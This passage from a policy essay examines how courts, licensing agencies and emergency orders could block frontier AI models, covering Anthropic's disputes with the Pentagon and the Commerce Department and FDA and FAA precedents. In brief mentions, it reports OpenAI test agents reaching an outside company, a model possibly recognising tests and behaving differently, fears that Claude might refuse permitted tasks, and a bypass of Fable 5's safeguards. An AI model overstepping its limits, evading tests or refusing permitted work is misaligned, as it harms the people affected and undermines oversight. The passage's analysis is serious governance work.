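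Anthropic would have to obey this law, so it has an interest in making a block hard to obtain. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when it wrote the letter. In June the Commerce Department had ordered it to keep foreigners from using two of its models, and MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute* says the company disabled both for all customers until the department relented. These interests justify reading the draft closely, though it would also protect other developers from a hostile official.

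A company spokesperson told Bloomberg that the proposals were "sensible policies" that would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Critics have focused on the thresholds and on state law. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* cites reporters' observation that the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people are high. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that Democrats have largely resisted weakening state safeguards, while technology groups complain about the cost of following different rules in each state.

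Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed caused harm on the scale of the draft's thresholds. This alone does not make the thresholds too high, because the test concerns the harm a model might cause. The requirement that the danger be imminent seems a bigger problem. If a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that could help someone make a pathogen, the attack might be a year away, but the last chance to prevent it is before publication. The reported thresholds also set the size of the harm but not how likely it must be, so a judge could reasonably refuse to act on a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths, although most people would probably want the model stopped.

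In September, a bipartisan group of senators debated a system in which the government could block an AI model and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. Two House bills would also let officials halt a model.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense helps show why it wants a judge involved. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that the company's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

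The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth said that other suppliers would never "hold any veto power" over the department. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use another law to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

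The department then made formal designations under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts and sued in both on 9 March.

| | Defence procurement law (section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | Injunction for Anthropic, 26 March | Refusal to suspend the designation, 8 April |
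| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department by 2 to 1, 25 September |
| Position in late November 2026 | Designation struck down | Designation in force; request for rehearing pending |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's entire justification was a four-page memo that officials wrote after two of the three actions she was reviewing. The government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic could reach into Claude once the military was using it, and conceded that the model was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. Its main remaining argument was that the department could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, given it no hearing beforehand and broken the procurement law.

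The judge could reach this conclusion without deciding whether Claude was fit for war. She compared what officials said with what they did, noting that they had kept negotiating with the company they claimed was a saboteur and later discussed work with its newest model, Mythos. She also left the department free to choose another supplier.

In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, treating the matter as a question of military judgment. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military purchases during a war (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical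 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Karen Henderson saw "a spectacular overreach by the department" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

Rao and Judge Gregory Katsas formed the majority in September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their finding that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. They accepted that the company might have "noble intentions", but held that the law concerned its actions and did not require a bad motive. Henderson argued in her dissent that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

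The two courts also disagreed about whether the department's procedural errors mattered. Lin held that they did. According to Anthropic's petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Washington majority treated the skipped steps as harmless because a hearing would not have changed the secretary's decision. On that reasoning, an official who is sure enough of the decision beforehand can skip the hearing. A law on AI orders should therefore void any order made without the required hearing, except in a short emergency.

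Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are little evidence for a forecast.

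Anthropic has so far won only partial protection. The injunction came 17 days after it sued, and the government did not seek an emergency stay. But by then the company had begun to lose business, and the surviving designation still keeps it out of defence work. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the Washington ruling could extend a law usually associated with hostile or compromised suppliers to American firms whose restrictions obstruct the government. Postell saw the same use of old laws during the pandemic, when governors relied on statutes that legislators had written for other purposes. The Congressional Research Service has listed waiting for the courts as one option for Congress in this dispute, but judges can only interpret existing laws, and Congress wrote neither of the laws at issue to settle how the military may use AI.

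### Speed, secrecy and technical skill

A federal judge can issue a temporary order within hours, even before hearing from the other side. That would have been quick enough to stop OpenAI from restarting its tests in early July, but nobody outside the company knew of any reason to ask for an order.

A full decision takes much longer. Even on an accelerated schedule, the Washington court needed more than six months to rule on Anthropic's case, and developers may release several models in that time. Review has little value if a dangerous model stays in use until the ruling, and the agency has in practice won without proving anything if a safe model is kept out of use that long.

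American surveillance law offers a compromise that would suit AI. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise the wiretap of a suspected foreign agent immediately but must apply to a judge within seven days. An official could halt a model at once, and the halt would end after a week unless a judge extended it. This resembles the provisional halt in Anthropic's framework. The Commerce Department lifted its June restrictions 18 days after imposing them. Under such a rule, it would have had to defend them in court or drop them within a week.

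Courts can manage secret evidence when the secrets belong to companies. In merger cases, judges routinely let outside lawyers see a rival's confidential documents on condition that they do not pass them on. Government secrets are harder to handle. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the air force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians killed in it. The justices did not read the report before accepting that it contained military secrets. Half a century later, one victim's daughter found the declassified report, which contained little about secret equipment and a good deal about poor maintenance. A judge should at least read the evidence that the government wants to withhold.

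Judges who hear only the government tend to agree with it. The US court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. Its judges point out that they send many applications back for changes first, so the figure overstates their compliance. Since 2015 the court has been able to call on security-cleared outsiders to argue against the government. A judge reviewing a ministry's secret AI system would need to hear from such an outsider in every important case, and the outsider would need access to the test results and expert help to interpret them.

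Few judges have technical training, although they already decide disputes about patents and medicines. They can appoint neutral experts but seldom do. Anthropic's draft would send every case to one court, which should help its judges learn. But that court assigns cases at random among many judges, so each might see an AI case only once in several years. A small panel of designated judges would gain experience faster, although presidents and companies would then take a strong interest in who sat on it.

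Expert help will not remove the uncertainty, and the Washington case suggests that judges respond to it by deferring to the government. Rao's remark about a black box supported leaving the secretary's decision alone, and it would also support leaving alone an agency's approval or its failure to act. A law should therefore specify who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The developer should lose if it wants to publish weights, because nobody can reverse publication. For a gradual release that the developer can withdraw, it is more reasonable to make the agency prove its case.

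### Who can sue when nobody blocks a deployment

A developer whose model the government has blocked has an obvious reason to sue, and usually the money to do so. The people a dangerous deployment puts at risk would have a much harder time suing in a US federal court, because they must show a concrete injury of their own. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a suit by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who believed the government was intercepting their calls, because they could not prove that the harm was "certainly impending". Proving that a new model will help a stranger attack a particular person would be even harder.

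People have the same difficulty with the government's own AI systems, since they may never learn that a secret system has singled them out. This is one reason O'Keefe wants such systems to need Congress's approval in advance when remedies after the fact are limited.

Members of the public also cannot easily make an agency act. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could receive an evaluator's warning and decide not to go to court, and no other federal agency could halt the model. That could well happen under an administration that has rejected calls for more oversight, as The Business Times reports. The courts would then hear about officials' mistaken attempts to block models, but almost never about their mistakes in letting models through.

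Congress could reduce this imbalance by requiring the department either to apply for a suspension within a few days of an evaluator's warning or to give written reasons for not applying. A judge could review those reasons. Congress could also let a state attorney general apply if the department does not. States already have somewhat better access to federal courts than individuals do. In 2007 the Supreme Court let Massachusetts challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and Massachusetts won.

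Dutch law allows a foundation to sue on behalf of the public. The environmental group Urgenda used this right to win an order making the government cut emissions faster, which the Netherlands' Supreme Court upheld in 2019. If everyone could sue this way over AI, competitors could use lawsuits to delay one another's models. Limiting the right to state attorneys general and registered evaluators, and requiring test results with each application, would make such abuse harder.

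## Licensing by independent agencies

Unlike a court, a licensing agency can employ its own scientists, and the developer has to bring it the evidence before anyone uses the model. If the agency is also independent, the government cannot freely dismiss its heads. A president who wanted a favoured company's model on the market would then have to persuade the agency rather than instruct it.

Many proposals for licensing AI borrow from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, attributes the FDA's power to its control over market entry. A drug company earns nothing from a drug the FDA doesn't approve, whereas the largest AI firms can treat a fine as an ordinary business expense.

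### How a medicine gets approved

Before 1962, an American company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. In September 1960, the drug firm Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor who handled the application, thought the safety data were poor. Each time she declared the application incomplete, the 60 days started again. She was still asking for data in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe limb defects in babies. But Merrell had already given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for supposed trials, which the law barely regulated, and at least 17 American babies were born with the defects.

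In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so a drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it. The company has to prove that the drug is safe and provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works. The 1962 law also gave the FDA control over trials. A company submits its plans, waits 30 days, and may then start testing on people unless the agency orders a hold. American drug law thus sets a waiting period for small, supervised trials and requires prior approval for general sale, and AI law could treat limited and general releases the same way. Internal use is harder to fit into this system, because a drug trial exposes only the people who enrol, while OpenAI's test agents reached a company that had not agreed to take part.

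Trials usually proceed from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients. After the trials, the company sends its results to the FDA, which takes up to 60 days to check that the application is complete enough to review. Doctors, statisticians and chemists then examine the evidence, often reanalysing the raw data, while inspectors visit factories and trial sites. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the agency aims to decide within ten months after that check ends, or six months if the drug would be a major advance.

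In difficult cases the FDA consults an advisory committee of outside experts, who question the company and the agency's staff in public and then vote. The agency can ignore the vote. In November 2020, none of the 11 members of one committee agreed that the main trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab was enough to show that it worked. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three committee members resigned. Because the committee had met in public, the public could see that the agency had gone against its advice.

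If the FDA will not approve a drug, it sends the company a letter listing what is missing. The company can supply more evidence, take the dispute to more senior officials or ask for a formal hearing. After a final refusal, the company can appeal to a federal appeals court, which must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. The drug stays off the market throughout. A patient who thinks the FDA wrongly approved a drug has no comparable appeal.

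### Approvals just before the deadline

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees so it could hire more reviewers. In return, CTV News explains, the agency had to decide on 90% of applications within 12 months or lose money. Congress shortened the period for most drugs to 10 months in 1997. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

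Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, tested whether these deadlines made approvals less safe. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they collected approval times for all drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, and checked whether the timing changed once the deadlines began. They found that the agency was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its deadline as at any other time.

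They then compared the drugs' safety records after approval. The trade magazine MM+M reports that the FDA had approved 97 drugs in that two-month window since 1993, and 14% of them later had serious safety problems, such as a withdrawal or a severe new warning, compared with 3% of 216 other drugs from the same period. That is about 14 drugs against six or seven, so the exact ratio is uncertain. FDA officials challenged some of the data, but the researchers stood by their main finding.

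It seems more likely that some reviewers who needed another month approved the drug because the deadline was near than that these drugs would have caused more trouble anyway. Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so be approved close to the deadline, but the comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline, which had probably been difficult too. Regulators do something similar without a legal deadline. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, they have approved nearly a fifth of all drugs in December.

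The researchers' remedy, quoted in Psychiatric Times, was "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines". An AI agency would face much stronger pressure to hurry, since a developer might replace its model before a ten-month review finished. Some deadline is reasonable, because otherwise an agency could block a model indefinitely without having to defend a refusal. But the agency should be able to pause the deadline when evidence is missing, as Kelsey in effect did, and its budget should not depend on how quickly it decides.

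### Why a regulator may refuse too much

A regulator that approves a dangerous drug can expect hearings, lawsuits and photographs of the victims, but rejecting a good drug draws less criticism because the people who die without it seldom know that it could have saved them. Officials protecting their careers therefore have reason to ask for another study. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 drug law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and had cost patients more than it saved them.

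The imbalance is smaller when the people waiting can organise. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency later created a quicker route to approval for serious diseases. Companies with pending applications lobby too, and the deadline study suggests that such pressure can make a regulator too lenient. AI developers are among the world's richest companies and would probably publicise a refusal. Those whose losses go unnoticed would more likely be small firms, or patients who might have benefited from research that was never done.

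The agency could also approve a deployment with conditions. The FDA, for example, can restrict a drug to certified clinics, or approve it on early evidence and require further trials. An AI agency could likewise allow a limited release and widen it in stages, though this would not work for a model whose weights have been published.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An agency can keep its formal veto while leaving most of the judgment to the company it regulates. No airline may fly a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified it. But the FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part, so the law lets it authorise people employed and paid by the manufacturer to make many of the findings on its behalf.

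For the 737 MAX, Boeing wrote software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. Boeing first designed MCAS to make small adjustments in rare, high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about these changes and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. By then the agency had delegated to Boeing most of the plans for certifying the aircraft. In an internal survey that year, 39% of respondents among the Boeing employees who did this work said they had perceived undue pressure.

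Faulty sensor data triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and the FAA did so two days later.

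Delegation left the FAA dependent on Boeing to tell it what had changed. This was only part of the problem, since Boeing also misled the agency, and a larger FAA staff might have missed the same flaw. A 2020 law now requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts for it, and to check certain critical design assumptions itself before it delegates.

An AI agency would be even more tempted to delegate testing, because many of the people who can test a frontier model already work for a developer. It could reasonably let developers' staff run routine tests, but it should itself test any new ability that might cause a catastrophe. It should repeat those tests after a significant change, such as giving the model new tools or more time to work, because the 737 MAX shows how much a late change can matter.

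### Existing and proposed AI regulators

The European Commission can block frontier models but does not license them. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model reaches the threshold for systemic risk, and it may then sell the model without permission unless the Commission intervenes. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

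The Commission is the EU's executive, so it is not an independent agency either. Its members may not take orders from national governments, but the European Parliament can dismiss them as a group, and the Commission's president can make any one of them resign. The AI Office, which supervises the models, is part of a department that also promotes Europe's technology industry. In November 2025, after complaints from companies, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk systems. A panel of independent scientists can warn the AI Office about a model, but the Commission decides what to do. The European Central Bank has much stronger protection, because the EU's treaties forbid governments to instruct it, and because its board members serve a single eight-year term.

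China comes closer to licensing. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, they generally cannot launch until officials accept the filing. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions. The model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. It should also refuse no more than 5% of a sample it should answer, which is an unusual and sensible guard against refusing too much.

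The administration had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, so a state can evidently check AI systems in large numbers before launch. But its tests mainly check for political dissent, discrimination and breaches of privacy, which a list of questions can reveal fairly well. The tests are poor evidence of whether an agent would break out of a sandbox. The rules also exempt systems that companies do not offer to the public. The administration shares its leadership with a Communist Party body, so its review gives no protection against government misuse.

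In the United States, a Senate bill would create an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to a model. That is enough time for serious testing, but far less than the FDA takes. The board's power would depend mainly on what happens if it has not decided by the 46th day. If models were then approved by default, a short-staffed board would let most of them through. If they were refused by default, the board would face the same pressure as FDA reviewers in the last two months of a review.

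Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill would permanently ban systems that outperform people at most intellectual tasks and temporarily halt work on some other advanced models. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would inspect powerful models before release. Companies would need its authorisation to develop them and its approval to deploy them. The department could also order a company to disable a dangerous system or disconnect it from the internet. Some decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide wrote about it.

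Since the bill covers development as well as deployment, it would apply to the internal testing that led to the Hugging Face attack. But a cabinet department is not an independent agency. The president could fire its secretary at any time, and a president who opposed limits on AI could appoint someone to approve every application. The department would presumably also judge models that the rest of the government wanted to use.

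### Outsourcing the review

A government that cannot hire enough specialists can license private organisations to do the checking. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would have the Commerce Department license independent verifiers. Over three years, a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to retain one. The verifier would assess whether the company was controlling catastrophic risks, including those from models it used only internally.

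To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its methods and the qualifications of its staff. The developer would have to give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the department and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not suppress unfavourable findings. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the response was adequate. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to send a supplementary report within seven days.

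Under the bill, a verifier could review but not veto. The bill's fines of up to $1 million a day per violation appear to cover violations such as denying access, missing a report or giving false information, but not rejecting the verifier's advice. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who alone could order the developer to stop. The model could stay in use until the secretary gave that order.

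State law relies more on what developers disclose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's SB 53, passed in 2025, as leaving developers to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors but does not require them to hire any. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report concludes that California needs stronger outside assessment and fuller information about serious incidents.

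Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose and hire its own verifier. The bill leaves most of the rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest to the Commerce Department. It forbids basing an auditor's pay for a separate yearly audit on the result, but the auditor can still hope that a mild report will bring more work. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies paid by the banks selling mortgage securities gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

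*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides good experimental evidence on how to reduce this problem. The experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the state's environmental regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it does not show which one mattered most, and a smokestack is easier to recheck than an AI model. Still, a levy on developers could pay for a similar system, with the agency assigning the verifiers.

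Verifiers would answer mainly to the Commerce Department, which could revoke their licences. It could do so, for example, if a model the verifier had passed turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This rule would give verifiers a reason to search thoroughly, but also to list every conceivable fault, which could obscure the important ones. Members of the public would have little recourse, because the bill would protect a licensed verifier from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone who was seriously injured, or a representative of someone killed or seriously injured, could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

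### What protection from dismissal does

Congress designed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, to be partly independent of the president. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law let a president remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of any of these faults and said only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

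On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 for President Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it for him. The ruling discarded what remained of a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from dismissal. Roberts argued that insulating an agency from the president does not free it from politics, because it often makes the agency more obedient to Congress. The three dissenters thought the history was far less clear and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice.

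A federal AI licensing agency would almost certainly fall under this rule. The Supreme Court treated making binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them as executive powers, and an agency that refused a developer permission to deploy would be enforcing the law against a private firm. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) notes that the dissent listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, among the agencies whose protection is now in doubt. President Trump had already dismissed one of the commission's members in June 2025, a few weeks after ordering the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

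The central bank is the main exception. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors the same day because of the bank's distinct history. On National Law Review's more cautious reading of that case, the constitutional question is still open. Either way, a new AI agency could not cite two centuries of precedent to justify similar protection.

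The ruling leaves more room for an independent body that only investigates. The Court observed that collecting information can be part of Congress's own work, and that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it. O'Keefe's proposed research office could therefore probably test models and publish its findings with staff whom the president could not dismiss, but it could not refuse a licence. Independent review is thus easier to establish in the United States than an independent veto.

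Congress can also regulate how an agency votes. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority to act, so that the president's party would need a vote from the other side. It warns that such rules could slow an agency down or stop it from acting. For AI, their effect would depend on whether the agency votes to approve models or to block them. Suppose approval took four votes out of five and the president dismissed two opponents. The remaining three members could not approve a model, so the dismissals would not help a president who wanted one released. If the agency instead needed four votes to block a model, the same dismissals would let every model through. A president hostile to the industry could use the first rule to prevent releases by leaving seats empty, and developers would need a way to challenge that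 in court.

These limits come from the president's powers under the federal Constitution, so a state could still protect the heads of its own AI agency from its governor, unless the state's constitution or a federal law prevented it.

An agency can have some independence even if its head has no protection from dismissal, as the FDA shows. Its commissioner has never had such protection and reports to a health secretary who can overrule the agency. In 2011 Secretary Kathleen Sebelius overruled the FDA when it wanted to let girls under 17 buy emergency contraception without a prescription, a decision that a federal judge later found unjustified. But in October 2020 the FDA insisted on about two months of safety data before it would authorise a COVID-19 vaccine, despite objections from the White House, which wanted one before the election. Its published standards, career scientists and public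 advisory meetings had given it a reputation that made it hard to overrule, and a new AI agency would lack such a reputation at first.

### Capture, staff and the missing test

An agency that is independent of the president can still come to serve the companies it regulates. AI Now Institute cites an estimate that fees from applicants pay for 65% of the FDA's work. The FDA negotiates the terms with the industry every five years, reports to companies on how it spends the money, and meets with them far more often than with the public. A levy set by law and paid into a common fund would give developers less influence, because they could not bargain over it or demand faster decisions in return.

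The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the computing and spending thresholds that determine which models and developers the law covers, but not lower them. A department friendly to the industry could therefore exempt more models by itself, but if cheaper training methods made smaller models dangerous, the department would need a new law to include them. A safer rule would let the department lower the thresholds but not raise them.

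*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) notes that American law already requires agencies to give their true reasons for a decision, not justifications made up afterwards. An AI licensing agency could publish its reasons for approvals as well as refusals, with the dangerous details removed. Others could then see if it kept approving models against its own staff's advice.

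Finding enough staff may be the hardest part. Developers pay far more than governments do, and people move between the two. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third now works for the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. Such moves spread knowledge and are not evidence of corruption, but an official who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason not to anger it. A cooling-off period would help, though if it were too long it might discourage good candidates from joining the agency. Staff also need protection from sudden cuts. In March 2025 the US health department announced it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA.

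Even a well-staffed agency needs to know what to test for. A drug trial tests whether a medicine helps people with a particular disease by comparing patients who take it with similar patients who do not. The same approach can work for a narrow AI tool, and *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for approval regulation, notes that the FDA had already cleared more than 800 medical devices that use AI. A general-purpose model has no single use to test. Tests can show that it is dangerous, but it may pass them only because the testers did not ask the right question, or because it recognised the test and behaved differently.

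The FRONTIER Act deals with this uncertainty by letting each verifier propose its own methods. Its legal standard is that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risks. The FDA weighs drugs in a similar way, but it has trial data, and no such data exists on the chance that a model will help cause a pandemic. Two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions, and developers would prefer to hire the more optimistic one. The department could reduce this problem by making all verifiers run a common set of secret tests alongside their own, and by changing the common tests often.

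*Certified Safe* recommends laying some groundwork before a government licenses frontier models. Waiting for a complete science of AI safety would be a mistake, though, because licensing can begin with the dangers testers can already find. An agency could require a licence to publish a model's weights, and refuse it if the model gave novices substantial help with a biological weapon in controlled trials. It could add other dangers to the list as tests improved. Passing would show only that the model lacked the listed dangers, so the licence should not protect the developer from liability for others.

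## Government emergency orders to stop an AI model

A licensing agency acts before people use a model, but the government may discover a danger only once the model is running. It may then want an emergency stop order, in which a minister or department orders a firm to suspend or restrict the model at once. This is an emergency power because one official acts on evidence few others can see, and any hearing comes afterwards. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued such an order to Anthropic, ten days after President Trump had set up a review of new models that was supposed to be voluntary.

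### The voluntary review

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It invites developers to let the government test their most capable models before release, mainly for their ability to hack. Concerns about American competitiveness had led the White House to postpone a signing planned for 21 May, and the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

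Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government can help choose those partners. The public launch may come some time after this early access for a few users.

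The order gives officials no power to stop a model that does badly in the tests. One clause rules out using the order to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials took longer than 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review could miss dangerous models if large developers declined to take part, if the NSA set narrow criteria, or if 30 days was too short.

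### The order of 12 June

On Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

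Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives two accounts of what followed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, claimed that the flaw could help someone get a cyber weapon working, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. CEPA, a foreign policy research group, adds that the US and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

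Outsiders could not tell who was right because the government published no evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government had also not released the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The letter became public only when Bloomberg obtained and published it on 16 June. The government's side came mostly from Sacks, who had left his post, and from an anonymous White House official. The Atlantic Council reports that this official described the order to Politico as a last resort after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate.

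### The law behind the order

The Commerce Department usually controls exports through a public list of goods and technologies that need a licence. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and privately. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the June letter cited two provisions. One covers uses by military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The letter did not identify any military intelligence use for the models, and it applied to foreigners from friendly countries as well as hostile ones.

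It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees only the answer, not the model's weights or code. The department said in 2016 that a technology is not released just because someone could access it.

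The department could answer that a foreign company might ask a model millions of questions and train its own model on the replies, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the rules do not treat sharing a compiled program as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

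Before the letter leaked, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal theory was plausible. Later assessments were harsher. Gizmodo quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, calling the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". The administration had also weakened its position in May 2025 by rescinding a rule that put the weights of advanced models on the control list.

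The Export Control Reform Act also made it harder to bring these points before a judge, because it exempts decisions like this one from the usual law under which courts set aside an agency's arbitrary acts. A company can generally still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but not merely that it misjudged the danger. A customer, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, but this left little time for a ruling. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that public access to Fable 5 returned a week later, on 30 June. The department did not need the agreement of a judge or Congress at any point.

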